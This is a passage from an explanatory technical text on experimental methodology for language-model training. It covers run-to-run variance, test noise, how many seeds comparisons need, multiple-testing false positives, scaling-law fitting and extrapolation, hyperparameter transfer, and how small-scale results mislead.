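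Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these sources on five tasks, including sorting photographs by their subject. They changed one source at a time, 200 times each, and held the others fixed. The choice of training and test examples caused the most variation. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the examples. Variance is the square of the standard deviation s, so half the variance is about 70 percent of s.

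The team also repeated the whole hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three common methods. The searches ended on different settings, which on average added about as much variance as changing the initial weights did. On the tasks they compared with published records, the total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one record to the next.

In reinforcement learning, the differences can be much larger. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated cheetah run, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. A statistical test gave p = 0.0016, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap between two groups from the same source. Someone who saw only the two averages could have taken them for different algorithms. Scores also varied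 with the software used. Three implementations of this algorithm, with the same network size, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on the task.

### How much language models vary

Pretraining a language model usually gives more consistent results. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Scores were similar across seeds, except that two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in the loss and ended with poor scores. A researcher who had trained only one of those two would probably have blamed the training recipe for the poor scores.

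The weights of the two bad runs began to look unusual long before their scores fell. But the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final result reliably, so using this method to stop bad runs early would save little time.

Measurements from 2026 cover a wider range of sizes. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports five runs of a tiny model, each about 27 minutes long, with different initial weights. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on pretraining one model across many machines, cites another team's four-seed results for a medium-sized model. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training on artificial sequences first helps a model learn from text, and repeats its main comparison with three seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a large existing model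 to reason in Greek.

| Model | Runs | Variation between runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million parameters | 5 | Loss: s about 0.003 | *Three-Phase Transformer* |
| 124 million (NanoGPT speedrun) | 8 | Loss: s about 0.0014 | djdumpling |
| 134 million | 4 | Loss: s at most 0.011 | *SPICE* |
| 3 billion | 3 | Average test score: 54.0 to 54.5 | *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* |
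| 36 billion, post-training only | 3 | Test score: 68.7 to 76.4 | Kirouane and Petrocheilos |

For comparison, cutting 30 of the speedrun's 1,440 training steps raised its average loss by 0.0038, nearly three times s.

The Greek project lost several weeks because the team ignored this variation. When scores did not improve, the team built five new sets of training data. Eventually it retrained one configuration, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe, so the team had to withdraw five conclusions it had written down.

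Three runs give only a rough estimate of s. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated 4.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Other measures varied little across the same runs. The model's reasoning was always in Greek, and its typical length stayed between 132 and 152 words. One run would have been enough to show that training had changed the language of the reasoning, but not whether it had improved the answers.

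### Noise from the test

The Greek team asked the same questions every time and had the model always choose its most likely next word, so the differences came from training. In many tests, a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same trained model gets a different score each time.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine finished models 20 times on each of several mathematics tests. The standard deviation of a model's score ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. Scores varied most on the smallest tests, such as the 2024 AIME competition, which has 30 questions worth 3.3 percentage points each.

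The questions are also only a sample of those a test could contain. If a model answers a share p of such questions correctly, its score on n of them has a standard deviation of about

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that gets half the answers right, the standard error from the choice of questions is 9.1 percentage points with 30 questions, 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the binomial formula behind these figures matched the variation they observed on three tasks. For the Greek project's 1,000-question test, Kirouane and Petrocheilos judged that the variation from training was about twice as large as the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

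Training noise and test noise call for different remedies. If a recipe's results vary by s₁ because of training, and a finished model's score varies by s₂ each time it takes the test, the average of m tests on one model has the variance

s² = s₁² + s₂²/m

With s₁ at 1 point and s₂ at 5, a single test gives s = 5.1. Testing the same model 20 times reduces s to 1.5. More tests can't bring it below 1, because the remaining variation is between training runs.

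In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much training noise affects different tests, using models with one billion parameters. They trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, and tested thousands of checkpoints. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, scores varied within a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of a run. The tests whose scores jumped most between late checkpoints were mostly those whose scores also varied between runs with different seeds. A researcher can therefore use a single training run to estimate how much training noise to expect on a test, but not to tell whether that run had an unlucky seed.

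Heineman and colleagues also tried scoring models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, instead of marking answers right or wrong. This gives a small model partial credit for getting closer. They measured how clearly a test separates models by dividing the spread between models by the noise within a run. The new scoring raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, the school math test, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems. It adds little or no waiting time, because the model no longer has to write out its answers.

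### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose a researcher trains two recipes n times each, the results for each recipe have a standard deviation of s, and the true difference between the recipes is d. The average of n runs has a standard deviation of s/√n, and the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of s√(2/n).

By convention, researchers accept a difference if chance would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. For a bell curve, this means that the observed difference must be at least 1.96 of its own standard deviations away from zero. To have an 80 percent chance of passing this threshold, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond it:

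d = (1.96 + 0.84) · s√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 · 2.80² · (s/d)² ≈ 16 (s/d)²

The unrounded factor is 15.7. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs:

| True difference | Runs per recipe | Runs in all | In sequence, 5 minutes each | In sequence, 10 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4s | 1 | 2 | 10 minutes | 20 hours |
| 2s | 4 | 8 | 40 minutes | 3.3 days |
| s | 16 | 32 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 13 days |
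| s/2 | 63 | 126 | 10.5 hours | 52.5 days |

The formula assumes that the researcher already knows s. This assumption matters most in the top row, because nobody can measure variation from one run. Underestimating s leads to experiments that are too small. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives an example in which a correct estimate leads to 17 runs per algorithm. If the researcher's estimate from five trial runs were 40 percent too low, they would choose seven.

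They also worked through a real comparison of two reinforcement learning algorithms. The average scores differed by 1,382 points, while scores varied by 1,341 points for one algorithm and 990 for the other. Five runs of each would have missed the difference 51 percent of the time, and ten runs would have missed it 19 percent of the time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos needed about 11 runs per recipe for a 90 percent chance of confirming their largest effect, and about 40 for an effect half that size, but both numbers were more than they could run.

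Repeated runs are independent, so a laboratory with enough chips can do them all at once. With 32 chips, the 13 days in the table become ten hours, although the total chip time stays at 320 hours. The same chips could instead try 31 different changes once each, alongside one run of the existing recipe. Repeats can't run in parallel when a single run needs the whole cluster. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 54 days, so 32 such runs in sequence would take 4.7 years.

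### False successes from many trials

Testing many ideas also produces false positives. If a researcher tries 700 useless changes and accepts each one that passes a test for improvement at the 5 percent level, about 35 will pass by chance. The same problem applies to AI agents that run hundreds of experiments without supervision.

Now suppose the researcher also tries 20 changes that really help, each with an 80 percent chance of passing. About 16 pass, along with the 35 useless ones, so about 69 percent of the apparent successes are false.

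Comparisons based on single runs do much worse. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated a researcher who runs each recipe once and accepts the new one if it beats the old one by at least as much as a typical published improvement. This researcher accepted about 10 percent of useless changes and missed about 75 percent of real improvements. At those rates, the 720 changes would produce 70 false successes and five real ones.

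Reporting the best of several runs exaggerates results in a similar way. Henderson and colleagues noted that this was not uncommon in reinforcement learning papers. If someone ran the speedrun's existing recipe 700 times, the best run would on average beat the mean by about three standard deviations, or roughly 0.004 in loss. That is about as much as the 30 training steps mentioned earlier would gain, without any new idea. One track of the speedrun therefore requires improvements to exceed chance variation, which Prime Intellect describes as a guard against "seed hacking".

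Colas and colleagues recommend dividing the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 700 tests, each would have to pass at about 0.007 percent. This brings the expected number of false successes close to zero but nearly triples the number of runs per recipe, from 16 (s/d)² to about 46 (s/d)².

Retesting only the apparent successes with new seeds takes fewer runs. About two of the 35 false ones would pass again, as would 13 of the 16 real ones. If d equals s and all changes share one set of baseline runs, the second round adds 832 runs to the first round's 11,536, or about 7 percent. The baseline also needs new runs, because an unlucky set makes many useless changes look good at once.

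### Getting more from each run

A paired comparison gives both recipes the same seeds, so that they start from the same weights or see the data in the same order. The researcher then looks at the difference within each pair. If paired results rise and fall together with a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs needed is about

16 (1 − ρ)(s/d)²

When ρ is 0.75 and s equals d, four pairs give the same precision as 16 uncorrelated pairs. At five minutes a run, the experiment takes 40 minutes instead of 2 hours 40 minutes.

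*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* shows the benefit of pairing runs by seed. The ordinary 3-billion-parameter model's score differed by up to 0.5 points between seeds, but the gain from the artificial sequences was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Pairing was not enough to establish a smaller effect on a grammar test, where the measured change ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 depending on the seed.

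Researchers also have to decide what to vary between repeated runs. If a hyperparameter search happens to find unusually good settings for one recipe, every run with those settings benefits from the same luck. The average of k such runs has a variance of

s²/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρs²

where ρ is now the correlation between runs that share the settings. However many runs the researcher adds, the variance stays above ρs². Bouthillier and colleagues found that 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights were worth, at best, about two runs with every source of variation renewed. Changing the data split, the data order and the other random choices as well made the 100 runs worth between two and 100, depending on the task. This took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours to repeat the hyperparameter search for every run.

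A researcher who picks the best of 700 changes by their scores on one set of text will partly select changes that happen to suit that text. Measuring the chosen changes on held-out text, which played no part in the choice, corrects for this, and takes only minutes for a simple loss. If the researcher then uses the result to choose again, the text is no longer held out.

Meeting the NanoGPT speedrun's significance rule takes little compute because Jordan set a fixed target loss, so contestants only need to repeat runs of the new recipe. With a standard deviation of 0.0014, ten runs must average about 3.2788 or lower to pass at the 1 percent level. The Yale students' ten runs, which took about 13 minutes of training in total, narrowly passed with an average of 3.2787.

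OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a 2026 competition to train very small language models, also sets a minimum improvement. Its *record submissions* rules require a new record to lower the loss by at least 0.005 and to show at the 1 percent significance level that the gain is real. Contestants who only speed up the software, without changing the model, don't need the statistical evidence. The minimum keeps contestants from claiming records for tiny gains that would take many runs to confirm.

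### Why many papers still report one run

Researchers who pretrain language models seldom repeat their runs, according to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026). It cites two recent comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that used one run per method, though its own main comparisons use three seeds. *SPICE* reports one seed per configuration and lists several other studies that do the same. Reinforcement learning studies commonly use five runs or fewer, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). These are researchers' descriptions of their own fields, and none is a systematic count.

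Researchers usually run few seeds to save compute, but *SPICE* also did so to leave more compute for tuning hyperparameters. This is reasonable when a poorly tuned baseline is a greater risk than random variation between seeds. Bad baseline settings favour the new method in every run, so adding seeds only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Large effects also need few runs. Djdumpling's team tried a design that made the speedrun 15 percent faster but raised the loss by 0.04, almost 30 times s, and one run was enough to reject it. Such quick screening seldom discards good ideas if researchers drop only the clear failures. Suppose an idea would improve the loss by s, and the researcher runs the old and new versions once each. The new version will look worse 24 percent of the time, but worse by more than 2s less than 2 percent of the time.

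A single run can still fail for reasons that have little to do with the idea being tested. Two of the ten largest runs in *PolyPythias* went wrong, and in one configuration of *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, one of three seeds failed to converge.

Small improvements are harder to ignore because they add up. Ten changes worth s/2 each would together improve the result by 5s if their effects add, but confirming each one separately takes 126 runs. A researcher can instead test them together. One run with all ten changes and one without would probably show that the package helps, but not which changes caused the gain.

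## How do researchers predict a large run from small ones?

Developers can't repeat a two-month run dozens of times to find out whether a change helps, so they experiment on small models and extrapolate. They predict the large model's loss with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate loss to model size, data and compute. To predict which hyperparameters will suit the large model, they use rules that adjust a small model's best settings as the model grows.

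### Fitting a scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularized the most widely used formula in their 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many different words could follow "She opened the". *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) fits the same formula to models of molecules. It attributes the second term to the limited capacity of a finite model and the third to limited data and training steps.

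Researchers find the five unknown numbers (E, A, B, α and β) by training a series of small models and choosing the values that best match the measured losses. Compute is about 6ND, because each parameter takes about two operations per token to run the network and four to compute the gradient. A larger model therefore sees fewer tokens at a given budget. Researchers often pick several budgets and train models of several sizes at each. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) trained 255 models this way, 85 on each of three datasets, with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP.

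The numbers in the following example are invented. A team trains three models with 20 tokens per parameter and wants to predict a fourth.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 200 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 5.0 (measured) |
| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.4 (measured) |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 (measured) |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.2 (predicted) |

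The loss fell by 1.6 and then by 0.8. If both terms shrink by the same fraction with every tenfold increase, the next drop is 0.4, so the predicted loss is 2.6 − 0.4 = 2.2. The drops from 2.6 onward add up to 0.8, so E is 2.6 − 0.8 = 1.8. Because the terms halve with every tenfold increase, their exponent is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30.

The team can't separate the effect of size from the effect of data with these three runs, because size and data grew together. Suppose it also trains the 1-billion-parameter model on 2 billion tokens and gets a loss of 3.0. Cutting the data tenfold doubles the data term and raises the loss by 0.4, so the data term was 0.4 in the original run. The parameter term makes up the other 0.4. In practice, a program fits all five numbers at once to dozens or hundreds of runs.

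The fitted formula also helps the team decide how to divide its compute between model size and training tokens. With the same compute as the 10-billion-parameter run, a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens would reach a loss of about 2.21 instead of 2.20. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β. The exponents are equal in this example, so A/N^α and B/D^β should be equal too.

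A fit that leaves out E soon predicts losses that are too low. Using only the last two runs in the table, the team would expect each step to multiply the loss by 2.6/3.4. They would predict 1.99 for the fourth model and 1.52 after one more step, which is below the irreducible loss of 1.8 that no model can beat. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports the same error with real models. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, a formula without an irreducible part predicted a loss 0.50 too low for a 12-billion-parameter model. Adding that part cut the average error on larger models from about 22 percent to 5.9 percent for one family of models and 10.2 percent for another.

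The fitting method can introduce errors even when the data contain no noise. One common shortcut plots loss against model size at each budget, fits a parabola to the U-shaped curve, and takes the parabola's lowest point as the best size. But the curve isn't exactly a parabola. Xu, Elmatad and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, applied the shortcut to published data for Llama 3 and found that it recommends too few parameters. They estimate the error at 6.5 percent of a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

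The formula also ignores batch size, the number of examples or tokens in each training step, so it treats many small steps and a few large ones as equivalent. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li, 2026) instead predicts loss from model size, batch size and the number of weight updates. Its predictions were more accurate than the Chinchilla formula's in experiments with models of up to 2 billion parameters.

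### Forecasts for larger models

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best-known early forecast. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data, by fitting a curve to results from models trained in the same way with at most 10,000 times less compute. The report shows that the actual loss was close to the curve. OpenAI published the prediction only after the model was finished, so outsiders had to rely on its claim that the prediction was made beforehand.

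A forecast published in advance is stronger evidence, because nobody can adjust the formula once the result is known. Marin's forecast for its Delphi models was within 0.2 percent of the final loss of a run that used 10²³ FLOP to train a model with 25 billion parameters on about 600 billion tokens. The forecast was based on runs that used about 300 times less compute, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's documentation for one of the smaller models. Marin's other forecast, for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for any one token, was too pessimistic, but Liang's announcement doesn't give the size of the error.

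Other teams fit a law on small models, then test it on larger ones left out of the fit. *Predict before you train* (2026) did this for models that analyse particle collisions, and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) did it for language models trained on the same text many times.

| Source | Models used for the fit | Models predicted | Error in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | About 300 times less compute than the target | One, with 25 billion parameters | Within 0.2% |
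| *Predict before you train* | 136 combinations of size and compute | Five, with up to 113 times the largest fitted compute | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at worst |
| *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* | 221 runs, up to 4 billion parameters | 24 runs above 4 billion | 0.79% or 1.34% on average, depending on the formula |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | 14 and 30 million parameters | 60 to 600 million parameters | Typically about 8% |

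The percentages make the forecasts look more precise than they are, because much of the loss is irreducible. In the invented example, more compute could remove only 0.4 of the 10-billion-parameter model's loss of 2.2, and this part shrinks by about a tenth when compute doubles. An error of 1 percent, or 0.022, is as large as the effect of 45 percent more compute. An error of 0.2 percent corresponds to about 8 percent more compute, which is still too large an error for choosing between two good recipes.

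Small models can also help a team predict the end of a run from its beginning. After suitable rescaling, the loss curves of models of different sizes nearly coincide, so a finished small run shows roughly what the rest of a large one should look like. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) uses this to stop poor runs early and to detect faults, which appear as departures from the shared curve. In three of four hyperparameter searches, extrapolating the curve predicted the final loss much better than the current loss did. The method has trouble when the loss jumps, as it did repeatedly in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run.

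### Carrying settings over to a larger model

A learning rate that suits a narrow network, one with few units in each layer, can be far too high for a wide one. A tiny example shows why, following the construction that *μpscaling Small Models* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses to prove the general result.

A network with an input of 1 and one hidden unit, whose incoming weight is 2 and outgoing weight is 3, has an output of 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. If the hidden unit is copied and each copy is given an outgoing weight of 1.5, the output is still 6, because 2 × 1.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 6.

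If the loss rises by 1 for each unit of output, training should push the output down, and the gradient for each outgoing weight is the value of its hidden unit, which is 2 in both networks. With a learning rate of 0.01, the narrow network's single outgoing weight falls by 0.02, which lowers the output by 0.04. In the wide network, both outgoing weights fall by 0.02, which lowers the output by 0.08. With a thousand copies, the change in output would be a thousand times as large as intended. Dividing the outgoing weights' learning rate by the number of copies corrects this.

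Incoming weights need the opposite correction. Their gradient is proportional to the outgoing weight, which has halved, so their learning rate has to double to produce the same change. Ma and colleagues' general rule for a layer is

η′ = η · k_out^m / k_in

where k_in and k_out are the factors by which the layer's inputs and outputs have multiplied. The exponent m is 1 for plain gradient descent. It is 0 for Adam, a common optimizer that brings all gradients to about the same size before using them. If every hidden layer becomes ten times wider, plain gradient descent keeps the same learning rate between hidden layers, while Adam needs one that is ten times smaller.

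With this rule, the network of copies behaves exactly like the narrow one throughout training, so both have the same best learning rate. A real wide model starts with different random weights in each unit and can learn things that copies can't. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Yang and Hu introduced in 2021, applies closely related corrections to such models to keep the updates in every layer from exploding or vanishing as width grows. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes how, under the standard setup, the weights barely move and the network's internal features stay frozen as width approaches infinity. A researcher using μP tunes one base learning rate on a narrow model, and the software calculates the rate for each layer of the wide one.

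Ma and colleagues extended this to large models that start from a trained small model's weights instead of random ones. Their experiments on simple networks, image networks and GPT-2 support the transfer across width, but they leave depth for later work.

Marin needed a broader rule because its models also differed in depth and length of training. It used a version of the recent Complete(d)P method and multiplied the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest Delphi run, with 628 billion tokens, this correction for run length alone cuts the learning rate to about 19% of its value. The accuracy of Marin's forecast is indirect evidence that the transferred settings were reasonable, since a badly chosen learning rate would have pushed the loss above the prediction.

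### How small can the test models be?

Many researchers distrust very small models for predicting large runs. In 2020, a team led by Kaplan at OpenAI concluded from scaling laws that parameters should grow much faster than data, and developers then trained several large models on too little text. Two years later, Hoffmann's team found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Later studies traced much of the disagreement to methodological details that affect small models most.

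Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that the main problem in predicting large runs from small ones is poor tuning. They trained models at seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, each about twice as large as the last. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the four sizes from 4 to 34 million, used the 67 and 134 million sizes to make choices about the method, and kept the 268 million size, eight times the largest in the fit, for the final test.

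At each model size, the team drew random configurations of seven hyperparameters, including the batch size and the learning rate, which ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1. It tried 867 configurations at 4 million parameters and 64 at 268 million, and trained every model on 32 tokens per parameter from the same collection of educational web pages. The smallest models trained in under an hour on one GPU.

The team then repeated the fit as if it had tried fewer configurations at each size:

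| Configurations per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate reliably |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but weak at predicting larger models |
| 256 | Accurate |

Other choices improved the law but did not determine whether it appeared. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error at 268 million parameters by 98 percent, and choosing the best configuration separately for each amount of data cut it by 50 percent. How parameters were counted, a frequent subject of dispute, made little difference.

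Small models need more tuning than large ones because good settings are rarer for them. Lourie and colleagues measured loss in bits per character, the average number of bits needed to encode each character of text. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. If researchers try four random configurations, the chance that at least one comes this close is 28 percent for the smaller model and 73 percent for the larger. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73 percent.

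A gap of 0.1 bits per character is still large. At about four characters per token, it is about 0.28 in loss per token, or 200 times the standard deviation between runs of the NanoGPT speedrun. A researcher has to get much closer to the best setting before the losses of different sizes line up. If random variation between runs is small, the expected distance from the best loss after M random tries shrinks roughly as

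M^(−2/γ)

where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in which a change of settings affects the loss. If γ is 4, quadrupling the number of tries halves the distance. If γ is 1, it cuts the distance by a factor of 16. Lourie and colleagues found that γ fell towards one as models grew.

This makes a thorough search practical, because the many runs it needs are small. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Trying 256 configurations at each of the four fitting sizes takes about a third of the compute of one billion-parameter run. The paper also derives a plan for dividing a compute budget between the sizes, with more going to the smallest and largest models in the fit because errors there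 change the slope of the extrapolation most. It does not test this plan.

Large models should be more forgiving of a slightly wrong setting. The team tried several formulas for how the best settings change with model size, and none did consistently better than assuming that they stay the same. The models ranged from 4 to 268 million parameters, so this is weak evidence against rules such as μP, which matter more when a model becomes much wider.

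### Why distant extrapolation fails

A law can fit small runs well and still predict much larger ones poorly. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of the four small sizes. The fits agreed near the data, but their estimates of E varied widely. As models grow, the other two terms shrink towards zero, so the prediction becomes little more than the estimate of E.

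The invented ladder shows how an error grows. Suppose the team had measured 2.62 instead of 2.60 for the billion-parameter model, perhaps because it missed the best learning rate. The second drop would be 0.78 instead of 0.80, and the same calculation would give 2.24 for the fourth model instead of 2.20. One step further, the error would be about 0.05. The estimate of E would be 1.88 instead of 1.80, an error roughly four times the original 0.02.

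Comparing two designs is harder still, because the gap between them may be smaller than the uncertainty in E. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for normalization layers, which keep a network's internal values in a stable range. The predicted winner at very large sizes depended on whether the two laws had to share the same E. The researchers therefore advise comparing designs near the sizes actually trained, and checking whether each design is hard to tune and whether tuning gets easier with size.

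Marin's success at 300 times the fitted compute doesn't contradict this. Its ladder started at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the largest runs in Lourie and colleagues' fit used about 2 × 10¹⁷. Larger models are closer to the irreducible loss, E, and a ladder gives a much better estimate of E once its losses start to level off. Marin was also predicting one recipe's loss, where an error of a few thousandths hardly matters, whereas a developer choosing between two recipes may need to detect a difference that small.

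### Does equal loss mean equal capability?

Users care about what a model can do, which its loss does not directly measure. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that two models trained on the same mixture of text to the same loss have about the same abilities. This holds even when the models differ in size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

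The relation between loss and a particular skill can have any shape. As loss decreases, a test score may stay flat for a long time and then rise, or even drop for a while. A researcher who only wants to compare recipes doesn't need to know the shape. If recipe X reaches every loss with 20 percent less compute than recipe Y, it also reaches every level of ability with 20 percent less.

In their comparison of normalization layers, Lourie and colleagues plotted scores on several multiple-choice tests against pretraining loss, and the points for both designs fell on a common trend. The models had at most 134 million parameters, too few to do well on hard tests. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, some models were trained on the same text repeatedly and others on paraphrases of it, yet all of them fell on a single curve relating loss to test performance.

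*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) questions how much an average loss can reveal, because averaging over many tokens hides which ones the model predicts well. A model might improve on common phrases, for example, while making no progress on arithmetic. The paper instead uses a neural network to forecast test scores from the losses on individual tokens. The equal-loss claim depends on whether models with the same training data and the same average loss also distribute their errors in the same way. If they do, the average is enough to compare two recipes, though it may still predict test scores poorly.

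Predicting a model's test scores is harder than predicting its loss. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) forecast how often a 12-billion-parameter model would solve test problems, using only models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful when some of those models had at least about a hundredth of the larger model's compute, and unreliable when none did. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI also forecast the model's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most 1,000 times less compute.

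To predict scores, Marin first extrapolates a smoother measure, such as the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. It then converts this into a score using a curve fitted to other developers' models. Below about 10²¹ FLOP, scores stay near chance even while the probabilities improve, so a small model's score would be almost no help in predicting a larger model's.

All this applies only when the data stay the same, which Lourie and colleagues call the most important limit of their method. If a team adds more code to the training mixture, the new model may write better programs and still have a higher loss on ordinary web pages, so its loss no longer shows whether it is more capable. Removing duplicate web pages, like the filter in the first section's example, also changes the data. After such a change, a team may have to post-train a model for each candidate mixture, as the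 Olmo team did, which takes longer than measuring a loss.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues found in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* that simple curves relate the losses of models trained on different datasets, and that predictions from these curves held up at 20 times the largest compute used to fit them. A team could use such a curve to estimate how low the loss would go on a new dataset without doing a full new series of small runs. The team would still have to test separately whether the new data made the model more useful.

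## Where do small-scale results mislead?

Repeating a small experiment shows whether its result holds at that size, but the result can still be wrong for a larger model. Better small experiments would have revealed some of these failures. Others appear only at sizes or run lengths that small experiments don't reach.

### Gains that grow with scale

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) put the resulting total gain in efficiency at a factor of 22,000 and looked for the changes responsible.

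They first ran ablations on a small Transformer, the design behind current language models. They varied components such as the optimizer and the normalization layers, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer from the older LSTM (a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory), reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and models that use only part of their network for each token brings the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

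The team then trained three designs at a dozen or more sizes each. It fitted a curve to the part of the loss above an irreducible 1.9, where C is the training compute in FLOP:

| Design | Parameters | Fitted loss above 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 1.6 to 29 million | 86.2 · C^(−0.093) |
| Transformer with older components | 1.6 to 29 million | 74.9 · C^(−0.089) |
| LSTM | 1.6 to 20.5 million | 39.7 · C^(−0.067) |

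The exponent determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, the modern Transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. Its advantage therefore grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. By the same calculation, the modern components' advantage over the older ones grows by only about 10 percent per tenfold increase in compute. Small ablations therefore measured those components fairly, but most of the historical gain came from other changes.

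A second gain that grew with scale came from correcting the rule Kaplan's team gave for dividing compute between parameters and data. Suppose Hoffmann's later formula is right. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the average budget that Gundlach and colleagues assume for a notable model of 2023, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, with a loss of about 2.22. Hoffmann's rule gives 5.8 billion parameters and 373 billion tokens, with a loss of about 2.12, and could reach 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, however, the difference in compute is about 1 percent by the same formulas, so someone who trained one model by each rule at that scale would have seen no reason to prefer either.

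Extrapolated to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues' results account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold, and these two changes make up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. The total is very sensitive to the gap between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents. It would be 485-fold if the gap were 25 percent smaller and 35,860-fold if it were 25 percent larger, even with the losses held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is within the measured range.

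More careful small experiments could have revealed both gains. Testing at several sizes instead of one shows that the Transformer's lead grows with size. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took three days on eight V100s, which are Nvidia chips from 2017. The causes of Kaplan's error included how his team counted parameters and their use of a fixed warm-up period, the phase at the start of training when the learning rate rises.

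Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more extensive tuning might improve the LSTM's scaling. They tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and gave each trial only 5 percent of the usual tokens. Lourie and colleagues found that even 64 configurations per size gave a poor extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that researchers long considered plain gradient descent inherently worse than Adam for Transformers, until a 2025 study found only a very small gap with the right settings.

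### Designs that change places

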